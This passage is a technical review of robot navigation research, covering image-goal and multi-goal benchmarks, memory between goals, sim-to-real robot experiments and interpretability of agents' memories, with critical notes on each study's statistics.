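The usual rule counts a stop within 1 m of the goal as a success, but a robot that has to pick up the object in the photograph may need to be much closer. In AnyImageNav, Deng and colleagues measured the robot's final distance from the goal camera's position and its heading error. Their system explicitly recovers the goal camera's pose using pretrained networks, without any navigation training.

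While searching, AnyImageNav compares DINOv2 features of the current view with those of the photograph. It marks promising areas on a map and uses them, together with distance and the amount of unexplored space, to choose where to go next. If the features are similar enough, a network trained for 3D reconstruction checks whether the photograph fits geometrically with the last few views. If the photograph fits, a second reconstruction network jointly estimates the camera poses of the photograph and a longer series of recent views.

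These estimates have no fixed scale or position in the building. But the robot has recorded where it took its own views, so the system can rescale, rotate and shift the estimated path until it fits the recorded one. Applying the same transformation to the photograph's estimated pose gives the goal's position in metres. The robot heads there and repeats the calculation whenever its confidence in the match reaches a new high.

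| System on Gibson | Success | SPL | Final position error | Final heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGPrompt, stacked version | 90.4% | 0.665 | 0.75 m | 13.2° |
| REGNav, a trained agent from 2025 | 92.9% | 0.671 | 0.50 m | 10.2° |
| AnyImageNav | 93.1% | 0.410 | 0.27 m | 3.4° |

The three systems succeed about equally often, but AnyImageNav stops much closer to the right pose. The comparison favours it because it has depth images and its exact camera pose, while FGPrompt has only a colour camera. FGPrompt's success bonus in training was also the same anywhere within 1 m and 25°, so it gave no extra reward for a more precise stop. AnyImageNav takes longer routes to achieve its precision, because it needs views from several positions to fit its path. It often has to travel farther even when the goal is near the start.

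On the instance task, Deng and colleagues report 82.6% success, a position error of 0.21 m and a heading error of 1.2°. They describe these errors as averages over all runs, which is hard to reconcile with 174 failures in 1,000 runs. If every failed run ended at least 1 m from the goal, the successful runs must have ended at most about 4 cm from it on average. The averages probably leave out some failures. Removing the repeated pose calculation raised the position error to 1.25 m and lowered success to 77.2%.

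Lookalike places make the confidence threshold hard to set. Lowering it made the system accept more wrong rooms and reduced success to 81.5%, while raising it made the system reject more correct rooms and reduced success to 80.7%. The researchers think false rejections do more harm because they send the robot away from the goal permanently, while a poor early match can improve as the robot approaches.

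Once AnyImageNav has the goal's pose, it navigates to known coordinates for the rest of the run. This works much better than the DEBiT experiment in which the policy received only pose and visibility. An important difference is that AnyImageNav has exact localization and can store the goal on its map, so it doesn't need a reliable new estimate at every step.

### Flying to a photographed viewpoint

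*End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza, 2026) sets a stricter version of the task for a small four-rotor drone, which must reach the photographed viewpoint within 0.15 m and 10° and almost come to rest there. The policy receives the current image, the photograph and its own previous command, and sets the thrust and rotation rates 50 times a second. It has no sensor for position, speed or tilt. The drone does not have to search for the goal, because the researchers chose starts where the view shared at least 20% of its content with the goal view and a clear straight line connected the two positions.

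Here too, an agent trained from scratch with reward alone never got past the easiest of 20 difficulty levels. Pre-training the visual network to predict relative pose and motion wasn't enough either. The researchers also needed a stage in which the agent imitated a teacher that knew its exact pose and speed. After this stage, the agent succeeded in 64.8% of 1,000 simulated flights in unfamiliar HM3D buildings, and further training from reward raised that to 82.3%. An agent that imitated the teacher without the visual pre-training also stalled at the first level.

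The drone needs memory for a different reason than a searching robot does. A single image doesn't show how fast the drone is moving, and the same difference between view and photograph may call for acceleration or braking, depending on its speed. When Nascivera and colleagues removed the recurrent memory from the visual network, the network's error in predicting pose and motion grew nearly twelvefold. Most of the increase was in the motion estimates, where the error in rotation speed grew by a factor of 23.6. Removing the previous command raised the overall error fourfold.

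The researchers compared the policy with a conventional controller that steers by matching points between the two images and, unlike the policy, receives exact data on its own motion. With a standard matching algorithm, the controller succeeded in at most 40.8% of the HM3D flights. It usually stalled, typically about 5 m from the goal. With perfect matches from the simulator, it succeeded in 74.6%, and nearly all its failures were crashes. The learned policy's failures were 89 crashes and 88 time-outs.

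SIGN, an earlier drone system, succeeded in 1.1% of the flights under the strict rule and in 53.0% under its own rule, which allows errors of up to 1 m and 25° and ignores height. Part of that gap arises because SIGN cannot climb or descend. In 25 real flights in an indoor arena, the policy of Nascivera and colleagues met the strict rule 84% of the time without further training, although about 30% of the video frames were lost.

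## Agents that are given more than one kind of goal

Separate PointNav, ObjectNav and ImageNav agents are hard to compare because they differ in their sensors and training as well as their goals. Researchers can reduce this problem by training a policy on one kind of goal and running it on another, or by giving one agent several kinds of goal in the same buildings.

### From photographs to words

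In *Zero Experience Required*, Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022) trained an agent with photographs as goals, then changed only its goal encoder, the part that turns the goal into a list of numbers (the *goal vector*). The agent learned from reward for 500 million steps, using one colour camera and no depth or position sensor.

To make the agent accept category names, the researchers froze the photograph encoder and trained a new encoder for names. They used about 14,000 pictures from the training buildings, with labels from an existing recognition model. For a picture with goal vector p and a name with goal vector n, the training error is

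$$L = \begin{cases} 1-\cos(p,n) & \text{if the picture shows the named object} \\ \max(0,\cos(p,n)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The error is smallest when the vector for "chair" points the same way as the vectors for pictures of chairs and at least 90° away from all others. The policy can then receive the "chair" vector in place of a photograph's, without any practice at finding categories. The researchers built encoders for sketches, sounds, room names and edge drawings (outlines of a view without colour or texture) in the same way.

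| Goal | Trained only on this goal | PointNav agent, trained further | Image-goal agent, no further training | Image-goal agent, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category name | 8.0% | 13.9% | 11.3% | 21.9% |
| Sketch of an object | 6.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 22.0% |
| Sound of an object | 6.6% | 12.9% | 4.4% | 18.0% |
| Room name | 8.9% | 13.9% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| Edge drawing of a view | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

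Without further training, the image-goal agent beat the directly trained agents on four of the five goals, but those agents had trained for only 20 million steps. When Al-Halah and colleagues trained them for longer, they caught up after an average of about 22 million steps on the first four goals, and after 416 million on edge drawings. For objects and rooms, then, 500 million steps of training with photographs gave about the same results as roughly 22 million steps of direct training. Combining the two helped more, since the directly trained agents never reached the last column's scores, even after 500 million steps.

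The PointNav column is a closer test of what an agent learns from each kind of goal. The PointNav agent had trained on the same data as the image-goal agent, but with displacement goals, and it did worse on every goal after the same amount of further training. A likely reason is that an agent given a vector to its destination gets little practice at searching. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the image-goal agent also started with a goal encoder already fitted to the new goals, while the PointNav agent started with only its camera-image encoder and policy.

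In *ZSON*, Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) began with CLIP's vector space, which already covered both images and words. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learned from 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The researchers trained an agent to reach the places shown in photographs, which they encoded with CLIP's image network. At test time they replaced the photograph with the word "sofa", encoded with the text network, and changed nothing else.

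ZSON succeeded in 31.3% of ObjectNav runs in Gibson buildings, compared with 11.3% for the earlier agent. Most of that gap came from a pretrained visual encoder and from training in 800 buildings instead of 72. When ZSON was trained in the same buildings and with the same type of visual network as the earlier agent, it scored 15.3%, so the new goal vector accounts for about 4 points of the gap.

Majumdar and colleagues also compared ZSON with OVRL, an agent that learned ObjectNav directly from 40,000 human demonstrations and had GPS+Compass. OVRL succeeded in 25.3% of Matterport3D runs and ZSON in 15.3%. The gap was smaller on HM3D, with 32.8% for OVRL and 25.5% for ZSON, and the SPLs were almost equal. But OVRL had trained in Matterport3D buildings and ZSON in HM3D ones, so the HM3D comparison favours ZSON. After 100 million further training steps with category goals in labelled HM3D buildings,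 ZSON's success rate reached 49.6%.

ZSON keeps some general knowledge of homes when the goal changes from a picture to a word. In the researchers' examples, it stayed out of the bathroom when told to find a "kitchen sink" and went to the kitchen when told to find "a sink and a stove". Its failures resembled those of ordinary ObjectNav agents. It stopped short of a visible refrigerator, never entered the room with the bathtub, and mistook kitchen cabinets for a dresser.

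CLIP embeddings of goal images mostly lose the exact viewpoint. Details such as the pattern of a wooden floor help to fix where a photograph was taken, but captions rarely mention them, so CLIP's training does little to preserve them. ZSON succeeded in 36.9% of ImageNav runs, compared with 54.2% for a version of OVRL trained on that task. Increasing the number of training buildings from 72 to 800 raised ZSON's ObjectNav success by 6.6 points but lowered its ImageNav success by 0.9, so an agent's category search can improve without its place recognition improving.

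This loss arises partly because ZSON is designed to accept words as goals. It encodes the goal and the camera view separately, a design called late fusion, which did worst in the ImageNav experiments of Monaci and colleagues. The stacked agents that did better can't accept a word because their first layer requires a second image.

### Success by goal type

*GOAT-Bench* (Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct comparison of goal types because it mixes them within each run. It gives an agent 5 to 10 goals in a row in an unfamiliar building. Each goal is a category name, a photograph of a particular object or a written description, such as "grey couch located on the left side of the room". The agent can use a depth camera and GPS+Compass, starts each search where the last one ended, and has 500 actions per goal.

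Khanna and colleagues tested one recurrent policy that received every goal as a CLIP vector, and three specialists, one for each goal type. On categories seen in training, the single policy found 25.7% of goals and the specialist 25.8%. On photographs and descriptions, the single policy did much worse than the specialists. Khanna and colleagues suggest that CLIP vectors capture what kind of object the goal is but not which one. The photograph specialist used a network pretrained to relate two views of the same scene, and it beat a map-based system, Modular GOAT, by about 15 points. On descriptions, Modular GOAT beat the specialist by about 5 points.

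Results from later systems differ on whether categories or photographs are easier goals. *UniGoal* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared its system with PSL and GOAT, two earlier systems trained for all three goal types. *From reactive to cognitive* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested BSC-Nav on similar tasks. *AnyGoal* (James, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) used GOAT-Bench.

| System | Category | Photograph of an object | Description |
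|---|---|---|---|
| PSL | 42.4% | 23.0% | 16.5% |
| GOAT | 50.6% | 37.4% | 17.0% |
| UniGoal | 54.5% | 60.2% | 20.2% |
| BSC-Nav | 78.5% | 71.4% | nearly twice UniGoal's |
| AnyGoal, one robot | 54.3% | 37.0% | 34.5% |

Descriptions do worst in every row. Photographs do worse than categories in four systems but better in UniGoal, which matches individual points between the photograph and the camera image. The difficulty of a photograph therefore depends heavily on how the system compares images. The first four rows use a separate benchmark for each goal type, so only AnyGoal's row compares the types within the same runs. Descriptions may do worse partly because of how they are written. Khanna and colleagues had language models generate theirs from object labels and positions, which produced phrases like a bookshelf "located above the box and next to the container".

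BSC-Nav's scores aren't directly comparable with UniGoal's, because BSC-Nav looks up goals in a memory that it builds while exploring, whereas UniGoal starts each run in an unknown building. BSC-Nav's efficiency figures may also follow a different formula. Ruan and colleagues report an SPL of 53.1% with a success rate of 38.5% on an instruction-following test, but under the standard definition, SPL can't exceed the success rate.

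In AnyGoal, the main cause of failure depended on the object detector. With SAM3, which detects most objects, the agent stopped in the wrong place in 80.2% of failures. With YOLO-World, which misses more, the agent ran out of steps in 42.3% of failures. James and colleagues conclude that better detectors shift the problem from finding the goal to verifying it. Perception errors also caused many of Modular GOAT's failures. When Khanna and colleagues replaced its predicted object labels with correct ones, success in the test with new categories rose from 24.9% to 54.3%.

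### Memory kept between goals

An agent that passed the oven while looking for a chair should find the oven faster when it becomes the next goal. Khanna and colleagues tested this by erasing the agents' memory after every goal. For Modular GOAT, which stores objects on a map, SPL fell from 0.176 to 0.094 and success from 26.4% to 21.2%. The single recurrent policy, which carries its memory vector from one goal to the next, changed less, with SPL falling from 0.094 to 0.090 and success from 16.8% to 14.9%. This policy often kept exploring when told to find something it had already seen.

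The recurrent policy's success rate rose from 10.6% on the first goal of a run to 20.0% on later ones. Khanna and colleagues take this as a sign that memory matters, but erasing the memory lowered success by only two percentage points. The drop should have been much larger if memory had caused most of the rise, so later goals may have been easier, perhaps because they were closer.

A map that persists between goals can also mislead. AnyGoal gives each patch of floor an estimate of its relevance to the goal, with an uncertainty, and never resets these when the goal changes. A new observation combines with the old estimate in proportion to how certain each is:

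$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma_o^2\,\mu + \sigma^2\,\mu_o}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_o^2}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2\sigma_o^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_o^2}$$

Here μ and σ² are the old estimate and its variance, and μ_o and σ_o² are those of the observation. Every patch starts at 0.5 with a variance of 0.5. Suppose the robot is looking for an oven and a patch of kitchen floor scores 0.9 with a variance of 0.1. The estimate rises to 0.83. If the next goal is a bed and the same patch scores 0.1 with the same variance, the estimate falls only to 0.5, the value for a patch the robot has never seen. James and colleagues regard the lasting evidence as an advantage. It would be for related goals, but the example shows that one search can distort the next.

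*NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results on GOAT-Bench so far. Its system gives a general-purpose AI model movement tools, a map and written records of earlier searches. It has no GPS+Compass and estimates its position from colour and depth images. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, it reached 83.7% of 2,669 goals. The same model reached 65.1% without the map, the records or the system's other aids, such as a second model that checks the goal before the agent stops.

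To measure the effect of memory alone, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, kept those aids, and varied only what carried over from one goal to the next.

| Carried over to the next goal | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Map and search records | 81.5% | 0.550 |
| Map only | 71.8% | 0.418 |
| Search records only | 68.9% | 0.398 |
| Neither | 66.8% | 0.374 |

The map alone adds 5.0 points and the records alone add 2.1, but together they add 14.7. A plausible explanation is that the model uses the records to choose which object or room to head for and the map to find a route. Keeping one conversation going across goals succeeded in 54.9% of cases, compared with 58.9% for starting a fresh conversation for each goal with no stored memory, perhaps because outdated goals and observations interfered.

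Information gathered for one kind of goal can help with another. The agent's notes on one house didn't establish whether two descriptions referred to the same refrigerator. After finishing a later task, the agent went back, looked at both sides of the refrigerator and recorded the answer. When it was later given a dark photograph of the refrigerator as a goal, it recognised it, while a version without these notes went to the basement to look for a second refrigerator. Mistakes can also persist through the notes. If the checking model accepts a wrong object, the error can enter the house notes, and correcting one record doesn't necessarily correct its copies.

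### Turning every goal into a point on a map

Most of these systems eventually convert the goal into coordinates, using the object's position in the camera image and a depth reading. Suppose the object appears 125 pixels to the right of the image centre, the focal length is 500 pixels and the depth is 4 m. The object is then 4 × 125/500 = 1 m to the right and 4 m ahead. If the robot is at (2, 3) on the map and faces along the y axis, the object is at (3, 7). This conversion from egocentric to allocentric coordinates is the reverse of the calculation that keeps a displacement goal up to date.

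BSC-Nav stores objects and visual features with their coordinates, and searches them differently depending on the kind of goal. For a simple category, a language model searches a list of recorded landmarks. For a photograph, the system compares the picture's features with those on the map. For a detailed description, an image generator first draws what the object might look like, and the system searches with that drawing. ZSON does the opposite by reducing pictures to the kind of information that words convey.

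The search usually returns several candidate points. BSC-Nav ranks them by the average of a match score and a closeness score, which falls from 1 at the robot's starting position to 0 at the farthest candidate. If the farthest candidate is 10 m away and has a match score of 0.8, its average is 0.4, so it ranks below a candidate 2 m away with a match score of 0.6, whose average is 0.7.

UniGoal can estimate where a goal is before the robot sees it. It turns each goal into a graph of objects and their relations, and a language model assigns the objects rough coordinates. Suppose the goal is a photograph of an armchair, and the model places the armchair at (0, 0), a lamp at (−1, 0) and a bookcase at (0, 1). If the robot has already found the lamp at (4, 2) and the bookcase at (6, 4) on its map, these two matches determine the scale, rotation and shift between the graph and the map, which puts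 the armchair at (6, 2). The robot then goes there to look for it.

This step contributed little to UniGoal's success, though. When Yin and colleagues replaced the language model's coordinates with random guesses, the success rate on photograph goals fell only from 60.2% to 59.1%. Replacing the guided search at the start of a run with plain exploration had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 55.1%.

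*LocalNav* (2026) converts a goal given as an object label into a displacement. A vision-language model issues a command such as "navigate" with the label of a particular chair. The system looks up the chair's coordinates in its record of the scene and passes them to a pretrained PointNav agent. A displacement is evidently enough to guide the last part of the journey, whatever form the goal first took, but it doesn't help the robot decide where to search or confirm that the chair is the right one.

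These systems represent goals as displacements because their designers wrote the coordinate conversion, built the map and chose a planner that accepts only points. The systems' success shows that this is good engineering, but not that a network would learn the same form through training. ZSON and the agent of Al-Halah and colleagues handle several kinds of goal with a vector that describes what the goal looks like or means, and no built-in step turns it into a position.

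One network can also learn several goal types without such a conversion. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on numeric coordinates, object goals and written instructions. Its training data include 922,000 examples with coordinate goals, which its developers use to teach route planning and obstacle avoidance separately from language. Displacement is one of the model's inputs, and the model may or may not use anything like it internally when it looks for an object.

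The recurrent policy in GOAT-Bench is the closest thing to a test of what training produces by itself. It received colour images and its exact position and heading, which are enough to locate an object seen from two places, and it trained for 500 million steps on all three goal types. It could therefore have learned to store objects as points. But its performance fell only slightly when Khanna and colleagues erased its memory, which suggests that it stored few objects in a usable way. It reached only 12.3% of goals in the test with new categories, though, and a more capable agent might have learned to remember more.

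## Tests on physical robots

Nearly all the success rates so far come from simulators. A physical robot stops when it hits a wall, has to estimate its own position, and relies on a camera whose images blur when the robot moves and a depth sensor that misreads mirrors. These problems could cause failures that the geometric analysis didn't predict, or hide failures that it did predict.

### One room, real and scanned

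Kadian and colleagues found agents exploiting sliding in an experiment that tested whether agents that score better in simulation also perform better on a real robot. The researchers placed tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 m by 10 m laboratory room, in three arrangements, and made a 3D scan of each. Nine PointNav agents then drove the same five routes three times in every arrangement, which gave 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours in total, compared with less than a minute for the simulated ones.

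All nine agents used the design of Wijmans and colleagues and had trained for 500 million steps in other buildings. They differed in their visual input (depth, colour, or depth estimated from colour) and in the simulator settings used in training. On the robot, a laser scanner replaced GPS+Compass, so the experiment tested vision and movement more than drift in the position estimate.

The researchers compared the nine agents' simulated and real scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if they show no linear relationship. Under the rules of the 2019 Habitat competition, which left sliding on, the correlation was 0.603 for SPL but only 0.18 for success. The success figure was low because almost every agent succeeded in nearly all its simulated runs, so their simulated success rates barely differed.

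They then tested the same agents at eleven levels of motor noise, with sliding on and off. The best match (0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success) came with sliding off and no noise. Real motors are noisy, so the researchers suspect their noise model didn't fit the robot.

Sliding had distorted the scores. Three of the agents, for example, had simulated SPLs of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80 in the scanned room with sliding on, and 0.70, 0.64 and 0.44 with it off. On the robot, their SPLs were 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58.

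Among the three agents with a colour camera, though, the one trained with sliding had the highest SPL on the real robot, at 0.61 against 0.44 and 0.33. It had also trained without motor noise, so the cause is unclear.

The improvement in correlation is uncertain. With nine agents, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97 for the higher success correlation and from −0.55 to 0.75 for the lower one. The researchers also picked the settings that best matched these runs, and they had no second room to check them in.

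### Following a pointer through a castle and an office

Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, tested PointNav agents in a furnished 19th-century French castle and a modern office building. Standard robot software estimated the robot's position on a map of the building. The agent received the distance and direction to the goal calculated from this estimate, along with colour and depth images, but not the map itself.

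One agent trained only in Gibson buildings, another only in a scan of the test building, and a third in both. The researchers kept part of each test building out of the training data.

| Training | Castle, simulated | Castle, real | Offices, simulated | Offices, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson buildings only | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Scan of the test building only | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
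| Both | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The agent trained on both was the most reliable. In the offices, its SPL was 0.922, almost equal to the 0.928 of a conventional planner that had the full map.

Sadek and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find out which sensors the agent relied on. This method calculates how much a small change in each part of the network's image features would alter the score of the action the agent chose. The goal pointer's influence stayed roughly constant during a run. The depth image's influence peaked when boxes blocked the way, and again at the corner of an L-shaped route, where it was concentrated on the side the agent was about to turn towards. When the researchers moved the same boxes out of the agent's path, the agent mostly ignored them. The images had no influence on the decision to stop.

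One would expect this from an agent that follows the pointer and uses its camera to get around obstacles. However, the evidence comes from a few selected runs, and a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. The researchers didn't cover the camera or falsify the pointer to see how the robot would behave.

They also didn't count failures by cause, but they report that wheels slid on slippery floors or ran into thick carpets, and that sensors failed at glass fronts and mirrors. The robot needed far more actions than the simulated agent to cover the same route. In simulated tests of the agent trained on the castle scan, camera noise made little difference, but motor noise lowered performance to about the level measured on the real robot or below it. That agent's failures on the real robot were therefore more likely due to poor movement than to poor images.

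Neither study provides much evidence about the predicted near misses, because both used the same position estimate to guide the agent and to score success. If that estimate is 30 cm off, the robot can stop 30 cm from the goal and still count as having reached it. Kadian and colleagues did check their estimate with a tape measure. Both systems also kept correcting the estimate against the robot's surroundings, so errors didn't build up as they do with visual odometry.

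### Looking for objects in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three ObjectNav systems on a wheeled robot in six homes new to all three systems. Each system made 60 runs, with six goal categories. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 1 m of an object in the goal category, with at most 200 steps and 20 collisions.

The *classical* and *modular* systems both build a map. A recognition network trained on ordinary photographs labels the objects in view, the depth camera gives their positions, and the system marks them on a grid of 5 cm squares. Once the goal category appears on the map, a planner drives the robot there. Until then, the classical system heads for the nearest unexplored area, while the modular one uses a trained network to choose a promising place from the map. The *end-to-end* system is a recurrent network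 with no map. It learned to turn camera images into actions by imitating 80,000 runs that people steered in simulation.

| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The last row compares two different agents. Gervet and colleagues trained four end-to-end versions and first tried them in one home, where the version that had scored 77% in simulation failed all ten runs. The version they tested in all six homes had scored 48% in simulation and scored 23% in the homes, a drop of more than half.

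The researchers blame the difference between simulated and real images. A recognition network trained in simulation had an average precision of 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end agent takes in images directly at every step, so its errors can accumulate. The other two systems plan on a map, where a sofa is a patch of squares marked "sofa" in both simulation and the real world.

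This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it, because the four end-to-end versions differed in camera settings, recognition network and training method. They scored 77%, 71%, 61% and 48% in simulation, and succeeded in zero, zero, one and three out of ten real runs, respectively. The opposite trends suggest that some choices suited only the simulator, but the real-world trend rests on four successful runs.

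Images may not account for all the failures either. The run-by-run results for the six homes include 46 failures by the end-to-end agent. Eighteen involved more than 20 collisions, eight others reached the step limit, and the remaining 20 ended early, presumably because the agent stopped in the wrong place. In one run the agent saw the toilet it was looking for but turned back towards the living room, and in another it kept returning to the kitchen to look for a television. The geometric analysis predicted these failures for category goals.

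The modular system failed for different reasons on the robot than in simulation.

| Cause of failure | Modular, simulation (1,093 runs) | Modular, real (60 runs) | Classical, real (60 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 10.1% | 0 | 3 |
| Faults in the simulator's map of walkable floor | 5.5% | does not apply | does not apply |
| Poor search | 3.0% | 1 | 3 |
| Depth sensor | not simulated | 5 | 6 |

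A modular system fails differently in simulation and in real homes because its parts receive different input. The simulator gives the robot perfect depth readings, but its scanned furniture can look so distorted that the recognition network misses it, and rough edges in the scan leave passages too narrow for the planner. In a real home, the furniture looks like the photographs the network learned from, but the depth sensor makes mistakes. Noise can close off a doorway on the map when the robot approaches at an angle. A mirror can add a second bed to the map, and reflections on a television screen can keep the television off it. An engineer who looked only at the simulated failures would improve recognition first, but that wouldn't have prevented any of the modular system's six failed runs.

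The simulated score of 81% is also generous, because it counts as successes 157 runs that ended at a suitable object without the right label. Without them it would be 67%. The robot's recognition network still made mistakes, since the classical system used the same network and failed three times because of it. The modular system's lead over the classical one may be luck. In ten runs only one of the two succeeded, and in eight of those it was the modular system. A split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the systems were equally good.

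Camera height can also cause failures. In *CSG-Nav* (2026), a robot reached a water cooler in all five trials but had difficulty finding another target, which was so far above the camera that it was often out of view.

### Photographs taken by other cameras

In image-goal navigation, systems can rank differently on a robot than in simulation, with the order reversed. *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) compares its system with FGPrompt, the agent that stacks the goal photograph and the current view. VLD uses a network trained on about 3,000 hours of video to estimate how many steps separate the two images. Its policy receives only this number, not the direction to the goal, so the robot turns on the spot and looks for the heading with the lowest estimate.

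In simulated Gibson buildings, FGPrompt succeeded in 91.1% of runs and VLD in 76.2%. Both were also run on a small wheeled robot in one indoor environment, five times on each of five routes, with the goal out of view at the start. There, VLD succeeded in 22 of 25 trials and FGPrompt in 15.

Most of the difference comes from one route. FGPrompt failed all five attempts on it, often by stopping far from the goal, while VLD succeeded every time. On the other four routes, VLD succeeded 17 times and FGPrompt 15. Milikic and colleagues suspect that FGPrompt's visual features, learned entirely in simulation, don't suit real images. Its training with sliding may also be a cause, but in simulated tests by Monaci and colleagues, an agent trained that way mostly got stuck and timed out rather than stopping early.

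VLD was reliable but slow. On the fourth route, its successful runs took an average of 343 actions, compared with 75 for FGPrompt and 28 for a person who knew the way.

A phone photograph differs from the robot's view in image quality as well as in camera height and field of view. *Real-world Instance-specific Image Goal Navigation* (2024) describes the difficulty of matching a user's sharp picture with blurred, low-resolution images from a moving robot, especially when the goal is as small as a cup or a book.

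In *SplatSearch*, Narasimhan, Lisondra and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome differences in viewpoint between the goal photograph and the robot's camera. Their robot builds a rough 3D model as it explores. When it finds an object of the right category, it renders the object from eight viewpoints, fills in missing parts with an image generator, and compares the resulting images with the goal photograph. In a real three-room space, the goals were a person, a chair, a television, a laptop and a backpack, photographed from the front, the side or above. The robot succeeded in 19 of 25 trials with the image generator and 15 of 25 without it.

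The SplatSearch paper doesn't report its physical-robot results separately for each viewpoint, so the best measure of viewpoint's effect comes from its simulated test of five systems on 100 ordinary photographs and 100 taken from more difficult angles. SplatSearch fell from 70% on the ordinary photographs to 63% on the difficult ones. An older system that matches the photograph directly with the camera's view fell from 56% to 22%. Without its rendered views, SplatSearch fell from 62% to 43%. A mismatch between cameras can therefore be a serious obstacle, but its effect depends on how the system compares images.

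Many physical tests of image goals are even smaller. *Robo-Cortex* (2026) reports that its basic system reached four of ten goals. In the failed runs, the robot typically started well, lost sight of the matching features, and kept moving without detecting the loss. *Think before Go* (2026) illustrates one successful run.

Some failures may be unrelated to recognising the photograph. In Nascivera and colleagues' flights, three of the drone's crashes came within 2.2 seconds of the start, while it was still more than 2 m from the goal.

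### Several kinds of goal on one robot

Giving the same robot different kinds of goals in the same buildings is more informative. Chang, Gervet and colleagues (2023) did this in *GOAT* with a four-legged robot in nine rented homes, using 675 goals divided about equally among categories, photographs and written descriptions. The robot stores pictures of each object it sees and the object's position on a map. It succeeded on 94% of the goals given as categories, 86% of those given as photographs and 68% of those given as descriptions.

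Chang and colleagues then changed what the robot could remember.

| Version of GOAT | Category | Photograph | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.3% | 86.4% | 68.2% |
| Goes to the nearest object of the right category | 94.1% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| Erases its memory after every goal | 76.4% | 59.4% | 45.3% |

The robot can reach a category goal by remembering where it saw an object of that kind, but for a photograph it also has to tell similar objects apart. When it couldn't, success fell by 58 points. Memory also helped with later goals. The full system's success rate rose from 60% on the first goal of a run to 90% from the fifth onwards. The version that erased its memory didn't improve, so the later goals can't simply have been easier, a possibility that the simulated GOAT-Bench results had left open.

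The system was designed to store objects this way, so the experiment shows how such a memory can be useful, not what a network would learn to store. Category knowledge also helped with goals given as photographs. In a separate test on recorded routes, the system matched 92.1% of photographs to the right object when it compared them only with objects of the same category, and 72.6% when it compared them with everything it had seen.

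In *GemNav*, Böhm, Rahman and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying only the form of the goal. They adapted a language model that accepts images, using 8.7 hours of recorded robot drives. On a clear outdoor route of 10 to 12 m, they gave it a photograph, a displacement or both as the goal, with five trials for each of two starting directions. They ran the same trials with OmniVLA, an earlier model trained on about 9,500 hours of data.

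| Model and starting direction | Photograph | Displacement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNav, A | 0.41 m | 0.43 m | 0.42 m |
| GemNav, B | 0.20 m | 0.39 m | 0.42 m |
| OmniVLA, A | 1.77 m | 0.32 m | 0.22 m |
| OmniVLA, B | 1.13 m | 0.48 m | 0.91 m |

The figures are average distances from the goal, measured where GemNav stopped and where OmniVLA came closest. OmniVLA did much worse with a photograph than with a displacement, but GemNav did not, so the form of the goal doesn't by itself determine how close a robot gets.

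However, the route was an easy test for photograph goals because it had no obstacles and the robot's own camera had taken the picture at the goal. On the courses with obstacles, the researchers always supplied a displacement, sometimes with a photograph as well. They leave the problem of stopping at a goal given only as a photograph to future work. Even with a displacement goal, a small rover failed to stop in one of three runs over rough ground, passing within 0.88 m of the goal and continuing.

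### Small samples and few buildings

Five trials per goal are common in these studies, but a robot that succeeds only 55% of the time will still complete all five in about one of every 20 sets of five trials. The modular system's larger sample, 54 successes in 60 runs, is still compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to 95%, even if the runs are treated as independent. Runs in the same home aren't fully independent, because they share the same mirrors, doorways and floors.

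Repeated runs in one building don't show how well an agent navigates in others. The agent that Sadek and colleagues trained only in Gibson buildings succeeded in every run in the castle but only half of those in the offices, so tests in one place would have been a poor guide to its performance in the other.

Comparing goal types across these studies is even less reliable. Gervet and colleagues' modular system reached 90% of its category goals and VLD reached 88% of its photograph goals, but the two had different robots, sensors, buildings and step limits. GOAT used the same robot for both goal types and scored lower with photographs than with categories, but this partly reflects the task, since only one object matches a photograph.

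## Decoding the memories of point-goal and object-goal agents

We can't tell from success rates whether a robot that stops beside the right chair remembered where the chair was or simply saw it. In *What Do Navigation Agents Learn About Their Environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) looked for the difference inside the network. They applied the same method, iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts), to PointNav and ObjectNav agents.

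### How iSEE works

The agents trained in iTHOR, the single-room part of AI2-THOR. Each stored its memory in a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. For each kind of goal, Dwivedi and colleagues used two versions of the visual network, a ResNet (a standard deep image network) and a smaller one called SimpleConv.

To collect data, people steered through the rooms and sometimes drove into obstacles on purpose. The researchers replayed these paths to each agent. The agent updated its memory from the recorded inputs at every step, but the recording determined the next movement. This gave every network the same inputs, including the untrained ones, which would otherwise have wandered near the start. The deliberate collisions also provided many examples of blocked space, which a good agent would rarely produce on its own.

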